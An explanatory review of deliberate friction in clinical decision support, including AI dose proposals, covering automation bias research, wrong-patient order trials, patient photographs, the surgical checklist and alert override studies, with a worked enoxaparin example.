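# Deliberate friction in clinical AI workflows

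## What is deliberate friction, and why add it to clinical AI?

Deliberate friction is a step meant to slow an action or make it take more effort, so that someone thinks or checks before it takes effect. Medicine has long used such steps. A surgical team stops before the first incision to confirm the patient's name and the operation, and prescribing software prompts the doctor to confirm an unusual dose. That software is one kind of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as a maximum dose. Newer ones use a trained AI model to analyze a scan or a medical record and propose a finding, a diagnosis or a treatment.

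Much of AI's appeal is that it saves time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Radiologists also found more cancers with it, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Deliberate friction adds time back, so it needs a justification. The usual one is that models are sometimes wrong, and clinicians who see a wrong answer often adopt it.

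### The forms of friction

| Form | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pause | Work stops for a set time, or until the team has done something such as reading a checklist aloud |
| Confirmation | The system asks the clinician to affirm or repeat an action |
| Soft stop | A warning appears, which the clinician can dismiss or override and then continue |
| Hard stop | A block prevents the action until someone changes the order or another person authorises it |
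| Override reason | The system asks a clinician who overrides it for an explanation, picked from a list or typed |
| Required review | A named person must examine an output or order before it takes effect |
| Cognitive forcing | The interface makes the user reason about the case before accepting advice, for example by committing to an answer first |

An override, in this vocabulary, is a clinician's decision to proceed against a warning or an AI recommendation.

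These steps make different demands. A pause gives clinicians time but leaves them to decide how to use it. A hard stop works even if the clinician is not thinking at all, but only if someone foresaw the error and wrote a rule for it. Required review calls for a second judgment, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Sánchez notes that a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

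Cognitive forcing changes when the clinician sees the AI output. Clinicians see it before recording a judgement in an AI-first workflow, and only afterwards in an AI-second workflow. Several experiments have tested the AI-second arrangement. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods researchers have used to try to preserve independent judgement and encourage closer scrutiny of AI recommendations.

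### One dose, five places to slow it

In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman weighing 80 kg is in hospital with pneumonia and gets a small daily injection of the anticoagulant enoxaparin to prevent blood clots. A scan then shows a clot in her lung, and an AI tool in the record system proposes a treatment dose of 80 mg every twelve hours. That would be right for a patient with working kidneys, but the tool used a blood test from two days ago, when her creatinine clearance (an estimate of how fast the kidneys clean the blood) was 53 millilitres a minute. This morning it is 27. The kidneys remove much of the drug, and below 30 the standard advice is 80 mg once a day. The tool has proposed twice the daily amount she should get, and the excess may build up and cause bleeding.

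Designers can slow the proposal in three ways. They can show the date of the kidney result beside the dose, so that anyone who looks can see the result is old. They can hide the dose until the doctor has entered one, so that a doctor working from this morning's result will see a different number and have reason to check again. Or they can stop the tool from proposing a dose when the kidney result is more than a day old, in which case the friction applies to the AI system and the doctor has a short wait for fresh data.

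Next, the doctor clicks to accept the proposal, which turns it into a draft order. A soft stop here can show the two kidney results side by side and ask for an override reason if the doctor continues. It can catch a contradiction between the proposal and the chart, but only if a programmer thought to include that comparison.

Signing makes the order active. Checks at this point can cover the whole drug list, and they may find that the small precautionary dose is also still active, in which case the nurse would give both. A hard stop is also appropriate here for doses that no patient should receive. A hard stop that checked only the dose would not help this patient, because 80 mg twice a day is an ordinary order. Only a rule that also checked the kidney result would block it.

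Pharmacist verification is a required review. A pharmacist who checks the chart independently can catch problems that no rule covers. For example, the chart may show that a patient on a full anticoagulant dose is scheduled for a lumbar puncture that afternoon, which is dangerous because bleeding near the spinal cord can paralyse. Whether the pharmacist checks the chart depends on the length of the queue, and perhaps on how persuasive the AI's rationale looks if it is sent with the order.

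The last place for a check is the bedside, where the nurse scans the wristband and the syringe before giving the drug. Some wards also ask a second nurse to look. These checks can catch the wrong patient, the wrong syringe, or a change since the order was signed, such as new bleeding. They will probably miss the dose error, because the scanner compares the syringe with the order, and the order itself is wrong.

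A check's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that it detects and corrects. If the five checks each caught half of all errors and worked independently, only 1 error in 32 would reach a patient. But they are unlikely to be independent, because the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse may all see the same confidently stated figure, and whatever leads one of them to believe it will tend to persuade the others too.

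### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error.

The best-known clinical demonstration of commission errors comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

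| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the other two groups to follow the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that in practice would send healthy women for further tests.

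The researchers did not compare the results in the table with reading without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported. The middle column therefore shows accuracy with the help of a correct suggestion, and part of the drop to the right-hand column may be the loss of that help. Twelve errors in 40 is also far more than a system in clinical use would make, as Sánchez observes, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have an unaided baseline, and incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. Incorrect AI advice does therefore make clinicians less accurate, but how much it does so in ordinary practice is still unknown.

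Omission errors are harder to see, because nothing appears on the screen. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its test set was deliberately rich in errors, but it still shows a gap in most of the forms of friction above. They are triggered only when the system produces something, so a soft stop on AI findings doesn't help when the AI fails to flag a cancer.

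In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan of doctors whose training ought to have made them harder to mislead. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*,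 lists 50 doctors as enrolled, while the published results cover 44, with 22 in each group.

Doctors with clean advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the clean-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who read it, because half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained no planted error and, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial could not measure whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

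Both experiments may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. Sánchez cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

A stricter measure counts only cases in which a clinician reached the right answer alone and then gave it up. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment, which is within the 6 to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. The experts assessed half of the patches under time pressure. This did not make the reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more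 on the AI. That is a problem for adding friction in a busy clinic, because a step that slows one decision may increase the time pressure on the next.

Slowing down is also unlikely to prevent many errors by itself. Sánchez finds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. The research therefore does not support the popular view that fast, intuitive thinking causes diagnostic error and slow thinking will fix it. A doctor who does not know that the kidneys clear enoxaparin would gain little from ten more seconds with the order, but much more from seeing this morning's kidney function result next to the threshold of 30, with or without a pause.

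The effort a check takes probably matters too. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez's untested hypothesis is that this difference explains why AI has helped in screening but did not measurably improve doctors' reasoning in a trial with GPT-4. Dratsch's suggestions to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) were mostly about informing users, by showing them the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reasons. He added that users should feel accountable for their own decisions.

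### Where the idea came from

The idea of slowing medical AI on purpose goes back at least to 2019, when the Italian researcher Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed "programmed inefficiencies", features intended to make a doctor's reliance on decision support less obvious or more difficult. Their prototype asked doctors for several inputs and showed them qualitative pictures instead of precise figures, which they argued can mislead. This departed from usual practice, since interface designers tend to treat effort and delay as defects. Cabitza's group later expanded the idea into a research programme called "frictional AI" and tried out such designs with radiologists.

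Besides single wrong answers, the programme is concerned with the risk that doctors who always receive the answer may lose the skill of finding it. There is little direct evidence of this. Sánchez located one study, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some or all of the fall.

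Many similar proposals have since appeared under various names. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues that well-placed friction can interrupt automatic behaviour and temper emotional decisions. *Outsourcing cognition* recommends "constructive friction", such as delaying suggestions or asking users to rate their own confidence before they see the AI's answer. For clinical software in particular, *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* proposes "risk-adaptive cognitive friction": links from each conclusion to the patient's original data, visible marks of uncertainty, and points at which a human must take control. It presents these as design hypotheses that still need testing, and much of this literature likewise consists of hypotheses that need testing.

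An older view is that designers should remove friction to make the good action easy. It follows from the work of the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who are known for the "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything. They use the word "sludge" for friction that gets between people and something they want or need, such as a thirty-page benefit form or a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Hospitals have plenty of sludge, and a designer who adds a dialog box for safety may be adding more. A box that asks why the doctor wants the full dose may be worth having if one doctor in twenty stops and checks the patient's kidney function, but the same box is sludge if every doctor just types a full stop and moves on.

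### Too little and too much

Friction is protective when it prevents enough harm to justify the time and attention it takes and the delay it causes. It is bureaucratic when it takes time or delays care without improving decisions, and hospitals often keep such steps for records or compliance. Even a step that catches some errors is not protective if the same time would have done more good elsewhere.

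Too little friction lets errors through. The woman with the clot in her lung gets twice her daily dose because the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse could each approve it quickly and easily. But too much friction delays care. If her order waits for hours in a pharmacy queue behind forty others that need no correction, she spends those hours without adequate treatment. Excess friction also wears out clinicians' attention. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reports studies in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts, and in some up to 73%, and became less likely to accept alerts as the number grew. This decline is known as alert fatigue. The figures may not hold for AI dose proposals, but the same clinicians will be reading both.

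Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, met both problems while building an AI tool that reviews a clinician's work during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how, when advice came too late, the clinician had already made a decision that was hard to reverse. Early versions also raised red alerts, the most serious grade, too often over details missing from the patient's history. In one test version, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert from an earlier stage of the visit while typing notes, the acknowledgement triggered another check. The engineers rewrote the trigger before release.

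Many designers now favour selective friction, which slows only cases chosen by risk, uncertainty or disagreement. Zwaan and colleagues have proposed a framework for choosing those cases. In the enoxaparin example, the workflow could stop a proposal only if the patient's kidney function has changed by more than a set amount since the result that the AI used. This rule would stop the enoxaparin order but let most other proposals through.

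## Do pauses before an order or a procedure prevent errors?

Short pauses prevent some errors. The best evidence comes from studies of wrong-patient orders, in which a clinician places a sensible order in the wrong person's chart. Researchers have tried to prevent these errors by requiring a click or a typed answer, enforcing a delay, or restricting the software, and they measured the results in similar ways. None of these studies tested AI output, so their relevance to AI depends on how closely AI errors resemble wrong-patient orders.

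### How researchers count wrong-patient orders

Hospitals once relied on staff to report wrong-patient orders, and staff reported very few. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page about its patient-safety research, gives the earlier estimate as nine a year for an average hospital. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) instead searched the ordering system for "retract-and-reorder" sequences as a sign of these errors. In such a sequence, a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes.

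To check whether the sequence marks a mistake, the researchers phoned clinicians soon after it happened. Of 223 sequences, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Applying the measure to a year of records from four hospitals, they estimated 5,246 such orders, a rate Columbia gives as 58 per 100,000 orders. One in 37 inpatients had an order in their chart that a clinician meant for another patient.

The interviews also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors, according to Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Typically a doctor opens a second chart to answer someone's question, goes back to thinking about the first patient, and orders in the chart that is still open. Clicking on the neighbouring name in a list, which early focus groups and surveys had suggested was the cause, explained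 only 10.6%.

The measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and fixed. Spector and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and happen up to 100 times as often as errors that reach the patient, which gives a trial enough events to compare. However, the count would also fall if a new check made clinicians notice fewer of their own mistakes. Typing a patient's initials seems unlikely to do that, though the measure can't rule it out.

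### Clicking against typing

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering system. The first group ordered as usual. The second group saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and could dismiss it with a single click. The third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a run of orders that one clinician placed for one patient.

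The click cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Typing cut them by about 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are rare, the reductions in odds are nearly equal to the reductions in rate. About a quarter of the events were not wrong-patient orders, so both checks may have prevented a larger share of the real errors than these percentages.

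Typing the initials probably worked better because the doctor has to recall which patient they mean to treat, and the system compares that answer with the open chart. A doctor who only has to click can miss a wrong name because they expect to see the right one. But typing also took longer, about 6.6 seconds a session according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, a 2016 report from a Bronx hospital that copied the idea. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of recalling the patient from the effect of spending a few more seconds at the screen.

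The Bronx hospital asked for the patient's initials and year of birth before an order. After one wrong entry, a second box appeared in case of a typing error, and another wrong entry blocked the order. The hospital reported that wrong-patient orders in its emergency department fell from 6.125 a week to 4. This is weak evidence by itself because it compares two short periods, and the second had only about 32 wrong-patient orders.

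The hospital's check failed when clinicians copied the initials and birth year from the patient header, which was still visible behind the box, as Last (2019) describes in *A Validated Strategy to Reduce Error in Electronic Orders*. The header belongs to whichever chart is open, so a doctor in the wrong chart copies the wrong patient's details and the system accepts them. The extra time per session also fell from 6.2 seconds to 4.0 as clinicians became familiar with the step. Some of that drop is surely due to practice, but some may be due to copying. Hiding the header while the box is open would remove that doubt.

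### What a 2.5-second delay costs

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested an enforced wait in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a box showing the patient's full name, birth date and record number prompted the clinician to confirm the patient's identity, and it could not be closed for 2.5 seconds. In this non-randomised study, they compared four months before the change with the period just after it and another period two years later, using inpatients, whose doctors did not get the box, as a parallel control.

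Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Clinician's summary). After two years the rate was still 24.8% below its starting level. Clinicians evidently did not learn to ignore the box altogether, even though its message is nearly always irrelevant and alert fatigue would lead one to expect them to.

Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each box, and Green and colleagues put the cost at 1.5 hours of physician time for each event prevented. The figure is worth checking, because it is easy to mix up orders and sessions:

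- 1.5 hours is 5,400 seconds. At 4.2 seconds a box, that is about 1,290 boxes for each event prevented.
- A fall from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 is 0.6 per 1,000, or one event prevented for about 1,670 orders.
- The box appeared once per session, not once per order. Both results can hold only if there were about 1.3 orders for every box.

That is a low number of orders per session. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders for the trial of clicking and typing, or about 3.6 per session. If sessions in Green's departments had been that long, clinicians placing 1,670 orders would have seen only about 460 boxes and spent roughly half an hour on them. One likely reason for the difference is that clinicians opened many sessions, saw the box, and left without ordering anything. If so, 1.5 hours is the fairer figure, since it includes the time spent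 on those boxes. Multiplying 4.2 seconds by 1,670 orders gives almost two hours, which is wrong because the box appeared once per session, not once per order.

The burden on each doctor is small. NEJM Clinician reports that the boxes take an average of 2.1 minutes a shift, or about 30 boxes. At that rate, a doctor would work about 43 shifts for each event prevented. Robert Wears titled his commentary in the same journal issue "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year".

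Those 1.5 hours prevent one order that the doctor would have cancelled within ten minutes anyway. The real benefit is preventing errors that nobody would have noticed, which Green's team did not count. If near misses are 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient, the top of Spector's range, and the box prevents both in the same proportion, then preventing one error that reaches a patient takes about 150 hours. Many of those errors would be minor. The Hospitalist's *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015), a digest of the study for hospital doctors, reports that only 21% of the retractions were for medications, against 41% for diagnostic procedures and 38% for nursing and miscellaneous orders. Whether 150 hours is too much depends on how much harm the remaining errors do and what else the doctors would have done with the time.

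### Limiting doctors to one open chart

If most wrong-patient orders happen because a doctor is interrupted and then orders in whichever chart is open, an obvious remedy is to allow only one open chart at a time. The SAFER Guides, US government recommendations for the safe use of electronic records, advised this in 2016, based on expert opinion and clinicians' accounts of their own mistakes.

*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system. Half could open one record at a time and half could open up to four. Over 18 months, the clinicians placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions. The middle columns below give the number of sessions per 100,000 that contained a wrong-patient order.

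| Setting | Limited to one record | Up to four records | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of sessions in the four-record group with only one open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) | 66.2% |
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89–1.11) | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70–1.28) | 83.4% |

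The limit made no measurable difference anywhere. This result calls for some caution, because the last column shows that clinicians who could open four records mostly opened one. The two groups therefore worked more alike than intended, which limited the trial's power, according to its abstract. This problem is smallest in the emergency department, where about two thirds of the unrestricted sessions had more than one record open and the error rates were still almost identical. Even there, the interval includes a reduction of up to 17%.

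Limiting doctors to one open chart may have failed because it did nothing about interruptions. A doctor who is asked about another patient still has to answer, and now must close the first chart, find the second, and later find the first again. Each search is another chance to open the wrong chart. Typing the patient's initials comes at a better moment, just before the order, when the doctor has already returned to the first patient's problem.

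The limit also had side effects. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the revised SAFER Guide dropped it. The randomised trial and several non-randomised studies had found no benefit, and clinicians reported risky ways around the limit, such as using a colleague's log-in or giving orders verbally. Ordering under a colleague's name leaves a false record of who decided what. These workarounds may also hide errors from researchers, because the retract-and-reorder measure only counts an order that the same clinician places, cancels and places again.

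Clinicians found the restricted system slow and frustrating, but EHRIntelligence's *Restricted EHR Configuration Does Not Improve Clinician Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that the restriction had no effect on measured efficiency in a substudy of 2,556 clinicians in the trial. A hospital that measured only clinicians' time would have judged the restriction harmless and missed the shared passwords.

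The benefit of the other checks also depends on the error rates in the table. If typing the initials took 6.6 seconds and prevented 40% of wrong-patient sessions in every setting, it would prevent one for every 1,350 sessions on the inpatient wards, where about 185 in 100,000 sessions are for the wrong patient. That is about 2.5 hours of typing for each error prevented. In the outpatient clinics, where the rate is about 8 in 100,000, preventing one would take around 31,000 sessions and 57 hours. The rate may be lower in the clinics because most doctors there have the patient in front of them.

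### Photographs in the chart

Showing the patient's photograph at the top of the chart is a frictionless alternative that a pause has to outperform. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department where staff had begun to photograph patients at registration. Clinicians made 186 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 without a photograph and 133 with one. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 43% lower with a photograph (odds ratio 0.57, 0.52 to 0.61). The equipment cost less than $1,600, and the extra work fell to registration staff rather than doctors.

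Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar result at three children's hospitals in the southeastern United States. Across 3.4 million ordering sessions, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower with patient photographs. If these results are taken at face value, photographs work as well as typed initials and require no extra effort from the doctor.

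The photograph results probably should not be taken quite at face value, because photographs were not assigned at random and the patients who had them differed from those who did not. In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph but also had fewer wrong-patient orders, which would have hidden some of the benefit. In the children's hospitals, intensive-care patients had about twice the odds of a wrong-patient order and were much less likely to have a photograph, which would exaggerate the benefit unless the statistical adjustment fully corrected for it. Black and Hispanic children were also less likely to have a photograph, so any protection would reach a smaller share of them.

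The Boston department's overall error rate also fell more slowly than expected. During the campaign, the share of orders with a photograph on the screen rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If photographs accounted for the whole difference of 53 errors per 100,000 orders, the overall rate should have fallen by a little over 1 per 100,000 each month, but Salmasian and colleagues report a fall of 0.19. Unless the paper misstates the units, either much of the difference had another cause or something else was increasing errors at the same time.

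Weatherford and colleagues nevertheless grade the evidence for photographs as "strong", a label they give to any practice that studies have associated with an improvement. Their summary of recommended practices omits typing the patient's initials, although a randomised trial supports that step and, according to Columbia University, an earlier guide recommended it. They may have left it out because their literature search covered only work published after 2016, and because practices that clinicians will not resent are easier to recommend.

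Other changes also work by making patients easier to tell apart. Hospitals often record newborns as "Babygirl" or "Babyboy" plus a surname. One neonatal intensive care unit switched to names that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl", and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% in a before-and-after comparison. Showing the date of the kidney result beside the enoxaparin dose would be a similar change.

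### The surgical time-out

The best-known pause in medicine is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, whose 19 items the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision (the "time-out") and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements over the same months could explain part of the change.

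Because of these results, health systems around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation.

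The Ontario study's 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That rules out a halving of deaths, which is roughly what Haynes and colleagues saw, but not a modest benefit. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths and complications, so a checklist had less to prevent.

The surgeon Lucian Leape, in an editorial published with the Ontario results, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams were not really using the checklist. The earlier study gives some support for this. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. In those hospitals, the checklist changed what the teams did. Ontario's compliance figures show only that somebody marked the checklist as done, which a nurse can do while the surgeon is scrubbing and nobody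 is listening.

This is an inference, since Urbach and colleagues did not watch operations. But observers have caught the same thing in other settings. Weatherford and colleagues mention nurses who get past a barcode check by scanning a copy of the patient's wristband away from the bedside, and the doctors in the Bronx similarly copied initials from the header. In each case the system records a check that nobody made. A hospital that requires doctors to tick "I have reviewed the AI recommendation" should expect near-perfect compliance and will learn very little from it.

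### From slips to errors of judgement

Spector and colleagues sort ordering errors by the mental failure behind them. In a slip, the clinician plans the right action but does something else, such as clicking on the wrong drug. In a lapse, the clinician forgets something they knew, such as an abnormal blood test that should have made them withhold a medicine. In a planning error, the intended action is wrong because the clinician lacks knowledge or applies a bad rule.

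Wrong-patient orders are mostly slips, which are the easiest errors for a pause to catch. The doctor already knows which patient they mean and needs only a reason to look and a few seconds to do it. AI does not remove this kind of error and may make it harder to see. A doctor who writes an order from memory in the wrong chart may notice that it doesn't fit the patient. An AI tool drafts the order from whichever chart is open, so the order will fit that chart even if it is the wrong one, and the doctor won't see a mismatch. Typing the patient's initials should still help in this case.

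The case of the woman with the clot in her lung is different, because her doctor has the right chart open and intends to order 80 mg twice a day. If prompted, the doctor would correctly confirm the patient and would probably confirm the dose too, because the AI has just supplied a reason to think it is right. A pause could help only if the doctor had seen this morning's kidney result and forgotten it, which would be a lapse. The success of typing over clicking hints that people check better when they have to produce an answer than when they approve one, but producing three facts about a patient is far easier than producing a dose or a diagnosis.

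The measure is also a poor fit for AI advice, mainly because it depends on the doctor realising within minutes that something is wrong. A doctor convinced by the AI will not cancel the order, so a tool with more persuasive mistakes will look safer. In one year at Spector's health system, clinicians cancelled 385,965 orders within 30 minutes. They reissued 112,114 of them for the same patient with a detail such as dose, frequency or route changed, and 11,537 for a different patient. A hospital could therefore count how often doctors accept an AI-drafted dose and then quickly change it, but it would first have to adapt the search, because the standard version excludes computer-generated orders.

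## When is it better to block an order than to warn?

A pause does little to stop a doctor who is sure of a wrong dose. A warning gives that doctor a reason to reconsider, while a block stops the order even if the doctor is not persuaded. Blocking is better when the order is almost certainly wrong, the mistake would cause serious harm, and the patient can get a safe alternative immediately. Few orders meet all three conditions, and blocking others can keep patients from drugs they need.

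### One order, two kinds of stop

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that compares each enoxaparin order with the patient's latest kidney result. When the doctor signs 80 mg twice a day for the woman with the clot in her lung, a soft stop shows her clearance of 27 and the recommended dose of 80 mg once a day. The doctor can change the order or click past the message, and either way the order takes effect at once. A hard stop shows the same message, but the doctor must change the dose or find someone who can release the order.

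*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a hard stop that clinicians release by calling a pharmacist or a medical specialist. The strength of the block depends on who can release it. If prescribers can release their own orders by picking a reason from a list, the block is little more than a soft stop with an extra step. Requiring a pharmacist to release them means that a second person looks at the order, but the patient has to wait until the pharmacist answers the phone.

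Some writers use "hard stop" more loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include one cleared by ticking a box. Evidence that "hard stops" work may therefore come from alerts that never blocked an order.

### Why a high override rate is not proof of carelessness

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians also checked whether the overrides were appropriate, and they approved between 29.4% and 100% of them. The ranges for the main types of alert were:

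| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The last range should start lower, because the review's own table of studies includes one in which only 12% of kidney overrides were appropriate.

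Clinicians often have a good reason to override. A patient with a recorded penicillin allergy may have taken a related drug several times without a reaction, and the doctor may know this when the software has no record of it. The override rate can therefore be misleading by itself, as two of the kidney studies show. In an intensive care study, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. In an outpatient study, clinicians overrode 78.2%, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. Despite their higher override rate, the intensive care clinicians made only about 12 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with about 55 in the outpatient clinics.

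Even these figures depend on who is judging. Reviewers approved 82% of drug-interaction overrides in one intensive care study and none in another. Each research team wrote its own criteria, so a difference that large probably reflects the criteria as well as the clinicians' decisions.

Five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug events, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. If most overrides of an alert are appropriate, a block would mainly delay good orders, so the hospital should narrow or remove the alert instead. If most are inappropriate, as in the outpatient kidney study, a block may be worth trying. Poly and colleagues note that recent findings support the judicious use of hard stops to reduce inappropriate overrides.

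### A block that worked and still had to stop

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that Strom and Schinnar's group published in 2010. The trial tested a block on drug orders at two Philadelphia hospitals. Patients who take warfarin, an anticoagulant, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. For half of the nearly 2,000 clinicians in the trial, the ordering system blocked orders for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. The other half ordered as usual, and pharmacists phoned them about the risk.

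The researchers called the block "nearly" hard because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection, as the reason for the antibiotic. They used the second route only seven times.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered a block. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Because reordering was common, the odds ratio makes the effect look larger than it was. Clinicians reordered about half as often with the block (42.8% versus 86.5%).

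The ten-minute limit may also have made the block look more effective than it was. If a pharmacist phoned a clinician in the control group after twenty minutes and the clinician then cancelled the order, the cancellation would not have counted. But the limit may also have hidden some good responses. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the block group were for warfarin. According to the on-screen message, clinicians could place a warfarin order if they stopped the antibiotic. A doctor who did that and reentered the warfarin order within ten minutes would have counted as a failure.

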